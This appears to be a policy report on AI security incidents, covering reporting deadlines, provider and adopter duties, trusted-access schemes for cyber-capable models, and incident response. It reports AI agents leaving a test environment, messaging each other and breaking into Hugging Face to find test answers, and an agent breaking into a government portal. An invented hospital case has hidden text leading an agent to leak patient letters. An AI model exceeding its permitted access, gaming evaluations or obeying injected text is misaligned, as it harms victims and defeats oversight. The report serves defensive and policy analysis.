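AI systems make a reported attack harder to assess because a few failed attempts to repeat it prove little. If a customer sends logs that clearly show an agent obeying hidden text and sending files to a stranger, they may be reliable evidence on their own, and the provider shouldn't wait until it can repeat the attack.

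If monitoring software flags an attack at two in the morning and nobody reads the alert until nine, the organisation probably isn't aware of the attack at two, because no one has assessed the alert. But a regulator could reasonably ask why an organisation that runs an agent all night has nobody to read its alerts. The reporting deadlines also keep running over weekends.

The organisation must also be able to prove when it became aware. The independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu (2026) notes that the first version of ENISA's platform doesn't record the moment of awareness for an exploited flaw. Staff should write down when the alert arrived, when the assessment began, when they became reasonably certain, and who made that decision. When in doubt, counting from the earlier time is safer. An early warning needs few facts, and under the Cyber Resilience Act, notifying does not in itself increase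 the sender's liability.

### Dividing the work between provider and adopter

Providers and adopters need information from each other to meet these deadlines. The provider often can't see what an agent did inside the adopter's network, and the adopter can't see whether the provider has recently changed the model.

Official texts divide the work between providers and adopters in similar ways. The UK government's voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI (2025) asks developers to release security updates and tell customers about them, and asks organisations that operate AI systems to log and monitor what those systems do. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to publish an address for vulnerability reports and to provide security updates. The AI Act's postponed rules will require adopters of high-risk systems to monitor them and to retain the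 logs they control for at least six months. The table applies the same division to AI products generally.

| Task | Provider | Adopter |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving reports | Publish a reporting address and have someone answer it at night and on weekends | Name the people who may send an urgent report |
| Knowing what is in use | Record every model version, with the time of each change to the model, its instructions or its filters | Keep an inventory of AI systems, with the version, owner, connected data and permissions of each |
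| Keeping logs | Record requests, tool use and blocked attempts | Record what each agent read, changed and sent in the adopter's own systems |
| Watching for misuse | Search for the same attack across customers | Look for unusual behaviour, such as files going to a new address or a sudden rise in spending |
| Passing on findings | Tell affected customers what happened, which versions it concerns and what to do | Tell the provider what the agent did and whether the suggested protection worked |
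| Fixing | Release the fix and state what it doesn't cover | Apply it, test it, and reduce the agent's permissions if no full fix exists |

The inventory is probably the most valuable item for an adopter. Without it, the adopter may spend most of the first 24 hours finding out whether it uses the product. Permissions belong on the list because they change more often than the product does. For example, an assistant that could only read calendars in March may be able to send email by June.

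Adopters also need to apply fixes faster than many do now. Help Net Security's *Week in review* cites an ENISA survey in which 45% of EU companies that manage IT services took over three months to install critical patches on their critical systems. Even when the provider fixes a hosted model, the adopter has to update any installed software and correct its own settings.

### What the contract should settle

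The main purpose of the contract is to get information from the provider quickly enough for the adopter to meet its own deadlines. The annex to Regulation 2024/2690 is a useful official model. It tells the cloud and managed service companies it covers to make their suppliers report incidents without undue delay, handle vulnerabilities, accept audits or supply audit reports, and return or destroy data when the contract ends. A hospital or bank can ask an AI provider for the same terms, and should settle several further points:

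- **Notice.** The provider should warn the adopter within a fixed number of hours of suspecting an incident. After the late notices of 2026, "promptly" isn't enough. An adopter with a 24-hour duty of its own might ask for 12.
- **Content.** The first notice should give the affected version, the time of the attack, the data and tools involved, and any known indicators. The provider can send the rest later.
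- **Logs.** The contract should say who keeps which logs, for how long, and how quickly the provider must hand them over. Six months is a sensible minimum, because the adopter may learn of an attack long after it happened.
- **Changes.** The provider should announce significant changes to the model in advance and let the adopter test the new version or return to the old one.
- **Emergency shutdown.** The adopter should be able to cut off the agent's access immediately, without paying a penalty or waiting for the provider's consent.
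- **Other suppliers.** If the agent runs on a third company's model, that company's warnings must reach the adopter too.

The contract can't transfer legal duties. A hospital that must report under NIS2 remains responsible even if its provider promised to file the report and forgot. The hospital and provider can share drafts, but neither should miss a deadline while waiting for the other's approval.

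A large AI provider may refuse to change its standard terms for a small customer. Hospitals could negotiate together through a purchasing group, or buy from a reseller that accepts the notice deadline. If the provider still won't promise quick notice, the adopter should give the agent less access, because the adopter may have to discover an attack on its own.

### An invented incident at a hospital

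In this invented example, a large Austrian hospital uses an AI agent from Hazel, a US company. Staff install the agent on their computers, and it reads referral letters, books appointments and sends email. It isn't a medical device and doesn't decide who gets treated first. Hazel has no office in the EU, but its authorised representative is in Ireland.

On a Monday morning, a hospital analyst notices that the agent has emailed patient letters to an unknown address. All times in the table count from that moment. Rows marked "due" show deadlines.

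| Time | Hospital | Hazel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | Switches off the agent's access to email and starts an assessment | |
| 2 hours | Tells Hazel what it suspects and asks it to preserve the logs | Opens a case |
| 6 hours | Confirms that hidden text in a referral made the agent send 900 letters; the hospital is now aware | |
| 7 hours | Sends its logs to Hazel | Begins to test the attack |
| 20 hours | | Repeats the attack in 7 of 40 tries and finds it in another customer's logs |
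| 30 hours | **Due:** NIS2 early warning to the Austrian authorities | |
| 31 hours | | **Due on a cautious reading:** Cyber Resilience Act early warning, through the Irish CSIRT |
| 78 hours | **Due:** NIS2 notification, and GDPR notice to the data protection authority | |
| 79 hours | | **Due on a cautious reading:** Cyber Resilience Act notification |
| Day 9 | Installs the update and tests it | Releases an update that makes a person approve each outgoing file |
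| Day 23 | | **Due:** final report on the exploited flaw |
| About day 33 | **Due:** NIS2 final report | |

Hazel should use the earlier deadlines, counted from seven hours, because the hospital's logs may have been convincing enough by then. It could argue that it became aware only at 20 hours, when it reproduced the attack, which would make its early warning due at 44 hours and its notification at 92. Hazel also has to tell affected users what they can do, and it shouldn't wait until day 9, because other customers can switch off the agent's email on the first day.

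The hospital should also tell the patients, because the letters contain medical information and the risk to patients is probably high. It must do this without undue delay, but there is no fixed deadline in hours.

If Hazel also developed the underlying model, and that model falls under the EU's systemic-risk rules, Hazel should consider whether this was a serious cybersecurity breach. If it was, and Hazel has signed the code of practice, it would have five days from becoming aware of the breach to send its first report to the AI Office. If Hazel became aware seven hours after discovery, the report would be due 127 hours after discovery. SB 53 and the RAISE Act wouldn't apply, because nobody died or was injured and the attack posed no catastrophic risk.

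The deadlines change if the agent does different work. Suppose it ranked emergency patients, and one died after the hidden text moved them down the list. From December 2027, Hazel would have at most 10 days to report the death under the AI Act. If the agent were a medical device, the Cyber Resilience Act wouldn't apply. Hazel would instead report the death under the EU's medical device rules, which also set a 10-day limit.

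### Whether compulsory reports reach other defenders

The Cyber Resilience Act has the clearest route for passing reports between countries. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* summary, the CSIRT that receives a report passes it without delay to the CSIRTs of the other countries where the product is available. It can delay passing a report on in exceptional circumstances, for example while several companies coordinate the disclosure of a flaw. In Hazel's case, the Irish CSIRT would alert the CSIRTs in Austria and any other country on Hazel's list.

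The information spreads less reliably after it reaches the CSIRTs. Market surveillance authorities receive what they need to enforce the law. ENISA adds the flaw to the European vulnerability database only once a fix or other protection exists and the manufacturer agrees. The reporting articles do not require a CSIRT to ask Hazel's competitors whether their agents obey the same hidden text. A good analyst might ask anyway, but would need to recognise the attack as a pattern rather than a fault in one product.

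Under NIS2, the authority should respond to an organisation's early warning within 24 hours where possible, and give advice on request (provision reproduced in Springlex, 2022). Other organisations learn less. According to a timeline from ENISA, national authorities send ENISA anonymised summaries every three months, and ENISA reports its findings every six. This schedule is useful for spotting trends but far too slow for stopping an attack.

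Reports under SB 53 are shared even less widely. California exempts them from public-records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. The office may pass reports to other state bodies and the federal government. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to report candidly, but another developer with the same problem may not hear about it for a year.

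CIRCIA puts more emphasis on sharing. According to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026), the plan would let CISA help victims quickly, find trends across sectors and share them with defenders. Its success will depend on the final rule and on how much CISA's reduced staff can do.

An organisation should therefore prepare a voluntary warning alongside its compulsory report, under the separate legal protections for such sharing. Once the Austrian hospital has confirmed the facts at six hours, it could send a one-page description of the attack to other hospitals and its national CSIRT. In it, the hospital would tell them to search for agents that read outside documents and can send email, and to switch off those agents' email until Hazel has a fix.

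## Who may use AI models that can find and exploit flaws

Warnings help only after somebody has found a flaw, but providers can affect who finds it first by deciding who may use their strongest models. Under trusted access schemes, only vetted users get a model's strongest cyber capabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI both run such schemes, and since June 2026 the US government has wanted to help choose the users.

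### Why defenders and attackers need the same skills

A defender repairing a program has to find its weak point and, ideally, prove that an attacker could use it. An attacker takes the same two steps and then breaks in. They differ in permission and intent, which a model usually can't determine from the request alone.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the example of a user asking for a Mac program that gets past the system's password store and decrypts the cookies saved by the Chrome browser. Cookies keep people logged in to websites, so a thief could use the program to take over accounts. A security tester could use it to show a client how much an intruder would gain from one infected laptop. OpenAI's general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused the request, but GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for vetted specialists, accepted it.

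In a staged release, the provider gives such a model to defenders first, then widens access once they have fixed the worst flaws or the provider has built better safeguards. Defenders have limited time because other developers catch up. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic expected many rivals to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and warned that those rivals could release them without safeguards.

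### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations and withheld it from everyone else. It thought that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. In its announcement, Anthropic named 11 outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. It did not name the other organisations, which numbered more than 40.

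On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. It chose organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, which the announcement does not list. Many of the new partners maintain software that other organisations depend on. Giving them some of the limited places is sensible because one repair can protect thousands of people who never use the model.

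Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports impressive early results. Most partners each found hundreds of serious flaws within a month. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. Mozilla's figure is the most convincing because it counts vulnerabilities that were fixed, not just reported.

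Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical severity. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these by 22 May. They confirmed 1,587 as genuine but only 1,094 as high or critical, so the model overstated the severity of many real flaws.

By late May the scheme had put defenders well ahead in finding flaws but only slightly ahead in fixing them. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 high or critical flaws, and they had patched 75, or 14%. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. The share patched is low partly because many reports were recent, and Anthropic may have missed patches that maintainers released without announcing them. But some maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

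Anthropic's separate Cyber Verification Program lets individual professionals who do vulnerability research or authorised break-in tests use its models without certain safeguards. The company plans to use the programme to offer Mythos-level capabilities to many more organisations for specific defensive tasks.

### OpenAI's Daybreak levels

OpenAI launched Daybreak in May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). The programme includes the company's earlier scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber. In August OpenAI divided it into two levels, Blue and Red. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been facing high refusal rates on the leading models.

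The last column of this table comes from OpenAI's own test of advanced requests, such as getting past a login or linking several exploits together.

| Access | What it opens | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use of GPT-5.6 Sol | General use, with filters that block many security requests | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Finding flaws, reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to incidents and checking patches | 2.0% |
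| Daybreak Red, with the older GPT-5.5-Cyber | Specialist research and testing | 57.3% |
| Daybreak Red, with GPT-5.6-Cyber | Authorised vulnerability research, proving that exploits work, and security testing | 95.0% |

Blue barely changes the result because it removes only the filters around the model, and GPT-5.6 Sol itself still refuses most of these requests. The test leaves out everyday defensive work, where Blue probably helps much more. A hospital that wants to review its own code should start with Blue, while a company hired to break into clients' systems will need Red.

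GPT-5.6-Cyber, the model available with Red access, scored below the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a test of finding flaws and writing them up. OpenAI attributes this to shorter, less detailed reports. Since maintainers already struggle with poor reports, a team with Red access may want to use the general model to write its reports.

By 3 September, 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). They include security companies, defence organisations and law enforcement. Others can benefit through a partner such as Accenture, IBM, Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike or Cloudflare. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes this arrangement, in which the partner uses the model on the customer's behalf without giving the customer direct access. OpenAI therefore has fewer organisations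 to vet, but relies on each partner to check that customers own the systems they want tested.

### The limits on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI set tighter limits for GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, it rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra* (2026), a rating it had never given a model before. The rating means that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working exploits without a person guiding each step. In one expert test, Astra built an attack that took control of a computer when its browser opened a single file.

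OpenAI planned to give advanced cyber access first to a small group of "alpha testers" and later to Daybreak Blue users. According to Fortune (2026), the testers include the US government, companies already in the trusted-access programme, and others who protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name them.

Everyone else gets a model that refuses more requests. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters and monitoring are meant to catch the remaining 8.5%. Accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk face broader refusals, but the company does not explain how it rates accounts. OpenAI expects the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work at first.

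Vetting users doesn't protect against a model that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions. It based one test on an earlier incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of the test runs, and Astra did so in none. If the monitor flags a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue. A flagged task that runs through the programming interface stops, so an adopter that uses Astra for overnight security work should have someone ready to notice when that happens.

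### Vetting, logging and ending access

A provider can check who an applicant is much more easily than what the applicant will do. OpenAI combines identity checks with limits on approved uses and signed statements that the work is lawful. A dishonest applicant can sign such a statement, but the statement gives the provider a clear reason to close the account. For the strongest functions, a provider should also ask for evidence that the applicant owns the systems or has the owner's written permission to test them.

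Attackers may also steal an approved account instead of applying for one. Since 1 September OpenAI has required people with individual Daybreak accounts to use hardware security keys, physical devices that stop an attacker from logging in with only a stolen password. Its help page, *Common Issues and Troubleshooting*, tells customers to check that they are using the approved organisation and the intended project, so approval doesn't cover everything an employee does. OpenAI manages Blue and Red separately for each project, which lets a company limit Red to the few people who need it.

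Logs let the provider look for misuse that it missed at the time. Anthropic keeps customer data from its public model Fable 5 for 30 days. It introduced this rule to study jailbreaks, and acknowledged that the rule hurt it with customers. Thirty days is enough to investigate an attack that someone notices quickly, but a victim may discover a break-in months later. Vetted researchers' logs are also sensitive because they may describe unpatched flaws. A provider could keep account names, times and types of request for longer than the full conversations.

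The companies have published much more about how people get access than about how they can lose it. OpenAI's August announcement lists the entry checks but gives no notice period or right of appeal. Some researchers lost access that month. Losing access halfway through a disclosure can leave a researcher unable to confirm a flaw or test the maker's fix, which also harms the people who use the software.

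A provider needs to cut off access without warning when it suspects misuse, since notice would give an attacker time to finish. That reason doesn't apply when a researcher loses access because the provider has changed its rules or replaced a model, so the researcher could have a few weeks to finish open cases. A sensible scheme would also give every approval an end date, withdraw it when the person changes jobs, and have somebody who didn't make the original decision hear appeals.

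### Section 3 of the executive order

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, which created the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, also gives the government a role in these arrangements. Section 3, as printed in the Federal Register, covers the models themselves. It gave agencies 60 days to prepare two things.

A classified test measures how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The test covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous only because it could help make biological weapons wouldn't qualify. Agencies share the results with developers "as appropriate", so a developer may not learn how its model scored.

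The other is a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model in development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to other trusted partners
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get early access

The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, not the public release. If a developer planned to give partners a model on 1 March, the government could start using it on 30 January. The order doesn't set a date for public release or limit how long access can stay restricted to partners. It also requires the framework to cover confidentiality, security, insider threats and intellectual property, since a copy of an unreleased model would be valuable to a spy or a competitor.

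Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing AI models. It uses the word "collaborate" and gives neither the developer nor the government an express veto, so it doesn't settle what happens if they disagree about a partner.

Before the order, Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their unreleased models, and the centre had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The order added the classified threshold and gave the government a role in choosing who gets access next.

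### What followed the August deadline

The 60 days ended on 1 August. A White House official told Axios that the framework was complete by then, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). Officials went through it with companies on 4 August. They planned to share the details only with participating companies and not to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covers, who may read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments.

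Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended the meetings. They told Axios that it covers closed models (which people can use but not download) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It excludes open models and states that nothing in it should restrict them after release, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports.

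There is a reasonable case for leaving open models out of the framework. Developers can't control who uses an open model after release, so a staged release makes little sense, and many of the strongest open models come from companies outside US control. But a capable open model is also the most likely way for attackers to catch up with defenders, and the framework does nothing to delay that.

The government has a good reason to keep the test secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to fail them. It has weaker reasons to hide the rules for choosing partners, the appeal process and the number of models reviewed, since publishing these would reveal nothing about how to attack a computer. Without this information, a power company doesn't know whether it can ask for early access or whom to ask.

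### Government influence over releases

Critics doubt that the arrangement is voluntary. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls it voluntary "in name only". Breaking Defense (2026) points out that developers can't opt out of the NSA's assessments. In the same article, Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objects that a company doesn't choose to have its model labelled as covered.

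Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck argues instead, in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, that a voluntary review is the most a president can create without Congress. He says existing national security laws give no obvious basis for forcing companies to submit their models. If he is right, a developer can decline the review without breaking the law.

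The government can still restrict these models through export controls, the rules on what companies may supply to foreigners. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) noted in June that the order's statement on licensing doesn't cover export controls, and that a covered model would be a strong candidate for them. The government used them to force the June withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, barring every foreign national from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific reasons, and the company could comply only by switching off both models for everyone.

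Anthropic spent weeks before the launch testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute, but this didn't protect it from a sudden ban. The company accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law with clear and fair procedures based on technical facts. The public explanation was still vague when the controls ended. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

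OpenAI came under pressure in the same month. It confirmed on 26 June that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a few organisations that the federal government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

The framework is legally optional, but these two cases give developers reason to expect trouble if they decline. Calling it "licensing" still goes a little too far, because a licensing law would give companies published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a way to challenge a refusal. The present arrangement gives the government some of a licensor's influence without giving companies those protections.

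Government influence can help, because officials have intelligence on attackers' targets and may pick a small utility that a provider would overlook. Providers may also have commercial reasons for their choices. OpenAI sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune, so it has a motive to favour large customers. Smaller AI companies worry that, with the rules hidden, Washington may be quietly deciding who gets a head start in the AI race (Nolan, 2026). Publishing the criteria for choosing partners would help with both problems, because outsiders could then check the choices against them.

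### How long the head start lasts

A head start protects an organisation only if someone finds the flaw, the maker patches it and the organisation installs the patch before attackers have a comparable model. If the lead lasts *L* days, the time left for installation is

*L* − (days the government goes first) − (days to find and confirm) − (days to patch).

The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that two leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. The table uses those two figures and Anthropic's longest estimate, 12 months. It assumes 30-day months, 30 days to find and confirm a flaw, and 14 days to patch it. The patching time is Anthropic's average for serious flaws that Mythos Preview found.

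| Defenders' lead | Days left to install if partners start at once | Days left if the government goes first for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 76 | 46 |
| 7 months | 166 | 136 |
| 12 months | 316 | 286 |

In the ENISA survey mentioned earlier, 45% of IT service providers took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems. With a four-month lead, all of these providers would finish too late, even if partners started at once. With a seven-month lead, some would finish in time, but the survey doesn't show how many, because "more than three months" could mean four months or a year.

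The assumption about patching is optimistic. Anthropic's average probably leaves out flaws that maintainers haven't fixed yet, and its disclosure policy normally allows 90 days before publication. If a maker used all 90, a four-month lead would be over before anyone could install the patch. A seven-month lead would leave exactly 90 days to install it, and the slowest 45% would take longer than that.

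The lead could be longer than measured if partners receive a model well before its public release, which is when people start measuring the gap, or shorter if attackers steal a restricted model or get round its safeguards. Two open-weight models are also a small sample, and a model that does worse on difficult test tasks may still be good enough to attack a badly defended company. Attackers are already using freely available AI tools. In August and September 2026, Chinese-speaking attackers used Cairn, an open-source framework for AI break-in testing, against at least 19 organisations and got into or took data from 10, according to Help Net Security.

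Attackers can also study a published patch to find the flaw it repairs, and sometimes have a working attack within hours. An organisation that takes 100 days to install patches is therefore in danger from the day a patch appears, however far open models lag behind restricted ones. A scheme that produces thousands of patches gives attackers many more opportunities to do this.

Early access helps most where patches can be installed quickly. A cloud company can repair its own servers, and a browser can update itself on most users' computers within days. Hospitals and utilities that install patches by hand would probably benefit more from faster patching than from a longer lead. With a four-month lead, an organisation that cut its installation time from 100 days to 60 would finish 16 days early instead of 24 days late. It would still need other ways to protect exposed systems during those 60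 days.

### Small defenders and public bodies

The largest companies got these models first, though many small organisations have fewer people to protect older systems. Anthropic expects that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools. Even if that means only 200,000, the roughly 200 Glasswing partners are one in a thousand of those who will need them.

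Anthropic can reply that small organisations benefit when the makers of their software use the model, and this is right for widely used software. A rural clinic doesn't write its own operating system and couldn't repair a flaw it found there. But the reply doesn't cover an old billing program that one contractor wrote for a town, or a water plant's badly configured remote access, because no Glasswing partner is likely to examine either.

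The executive order requires CISA to make security tools easier for small operators to obtain. These may include covered frontier models "where appropriate", but the order doesn't guarantee anyone access.

OpenAI has made the largest public offer. On 3 September it committed $1 billion to subsidised Daybreak access, training and support, and aims to have organisations use it within six months. American water and electricity operators, local governments, community banks, charities and open-source maintainers come first, with partner countries to follow. The $1 billion isn't a cash grant, and the announcement doesn't give separate amounts for model use and human help. This matters because a town with one IT employee may need a person to install fixes more than it needs another list of flaws. The six-month target could encourage organisations to run large scans before they have anyone to deal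 with the results.

OpenAI's pilot with the Multi-State ISAC comes closer to meeting that need because it combines access with training and direct help with checking findings and arranging repairs. The Center for Internet Security (2026), which runs the ISAC, plans to include organisations of different sizes and levels of experience and to publish guidance for others. It hasn't said how many will take part. The published results should include how many flaws each participant fixed and how many hours the work took, so that similar towns can judge whether they could do the same.

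A small organisation without direct access can ask whether its security company is a Daybreak partner, and can also apply directly to the subsidised programme. Before running a scan, it should list its systems, decide who will install the fixes, and find out which of its suppliers still release patches. If nobody is available to act on the findings, it should spend the first months closing unnecessary remote access and installing patches faster, neither of which requires a restricted model.

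## Cutting off access and warning others during an incident

Some attackers get access to AI models despite vetting, and in several incidents in 2026, AI agents broke into outside organisations without being told to. In both cases, somebody has to stop the activity, find out who has been harmed and warn them. One organisation can rarely do all of this. A provider can close an account on its model, but the attacker's servers may belong to a cloud company, and only the victim can change its own passwords.

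### The order of work

| Step | Who can take it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the attack | The provider, cloud host or adopter, each from its own records | Check that the activity is real and whether it is still going on |
| 2. Preserve evidence | Everyone who holds logs | Copy logs, account records and affected files before anything overwrites them |
| 3. Suspend accounts and keys | The provider for AI accounts; the cloud host for servers and storage; the adopter for its own staff and software | Block their use without deleting them |
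| 4. Limit the agent's permissions | The adopter, or the provider if it runs the agent | Stop the agent from sending, changing or running anything, or switch it off |
| 5. Warn victims | Whoever can see the targets; the national body if a victim doesn't answer | Say what happened, when, and what to do now |
| 6. Tell other providers and the national body | Usually the provider; the adopter if it is the victim | Send the indicators and the attack pattern |
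| 7. Restore access | Whoever cut it off | Reopen in stages, after testing the fix |

A key here is a code that lets software use a paid service without a person logging in. Authorities appear in few of the rows because they usually can't close an account themselves and have to ask the company or obtain a legal order. They can warn a whole sector, put victims in touch with one another, and investigate.

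The steps overlap in practice. If an agent is sending out patient files, the adopter should cut the agent's outgoing connections without waiting to finish copying the logs. The FBI gives similar advice in its November warning about an attack tool called ARTEX. According to Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX* (2026), organisations should preserve login records and technical evidence without delaying urgent containment, and revoke credentials once the evidence is safe. Any legal reporting deadlines run at the same time.

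### How OpenAI and Hugging Face handled the July breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models got onto the internet, which they were not supposed to do, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test.

Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion without knowing whose model was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and informed law enforcement. Hugging Face also advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for recent activity.

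OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about its internal systems at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the same account and an OpenAI server name in its own investigation.

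Two companies working separately connected their cases within a day by comparing a few indicators. They could do so because OpenAI had kept the files. If its staff had only wanted to remove the agents' storage, they might have deleted the best evidence of where the agents had been.

OpenAI could have acted much earlier. An internal team noticed in late May that agents were leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cyber test, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July and revoked the agents' credentials. But the leaders of the response still didn't understand why the messages mattered, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The agents reached the internet again the next day.

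Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the incident as a failure both to notice warning signs and to act on them. The failure to act seems more serious, because employees had seen the central facts six weeks before the breach, but those facts didn't reach someone who could put them together and stop the tests.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) commits the company to clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, whereas on 27 June the test kept running by default. The new rule would have helped in June only if OpenAI had rated that alert as one of the most severe, and the company was still developing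 its severity levels in August.

OpenAI also now requires automated monitoring of its strongest models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI already knew what had happened when it improved the monitoring.

Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Their review therefore can't explain why staff let the tests continue in June.

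### The 84 days before the Medicare notice

Hugging Face found the intruder itself, but Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's Medicare health insurance, learned of its breach from OpenAI. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the agency's statistics portal on 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia) and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had read patient records. The company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed at a parliamentary inquiry that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI hadn't told the agency.

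OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the access. Better monitoring might have shortened the 55 days before the company had a record of the breach, but it chose to wait the other 29. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI "wanted to understand more of the facts" before speaking to those affected (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). That is a poor reason to delay a first notice, because the agency could have taken the portal offline while OpenAI kept investigating.

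The email then went to an inbox for public tip-offs, which often received hoaxes and which staff checked once a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours after it arrived and began validating it after the weekend. On 15 September they confirmed the vulnerability, informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, and took the portal offline at 6 pm, more than five and a half days after the email. The Prime Minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute did not hear until 19 September.

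The agency caused some of this delay itself. But a provider that discovers its agent has broken into a government system should telephone the agency and inform the national cyber body the same day. To help the agency rule out a hoax, the caller can give a reference number and ask the agency to ring back through the provider's published switchboard. Andrew Charlton, an Australian assistant minister, said that notices should be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's notice had failed on these points (The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI* (2026)). Timeliness and completeness conflict in the first hours, and timeliness should come first.

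| Case | Event | Provider's discovery | Notice to victims | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, people using Claude to spy | September 2025 | Mid-September 2025 | During an investigation of about ten days | Mid-November 2025 |
| Hugging Face, OpenAI agents | 11–13 July 2026 | Alert on 19 July, link found on 20 July | 20 July, nine days after the break-in began | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
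| Medicare portal, OpenAI agent | 18 June 2026 | By 12 August | 10 September, 84 days after the access | Late September, by the Prime Minister |

Hugging Face received the fastest notice but needed it least, because it had already published its own account of the break-in when OpenAI called. It mainly learned who was responsible. Services Australia was notified more slowly, and only then learned that there had been a break-in.

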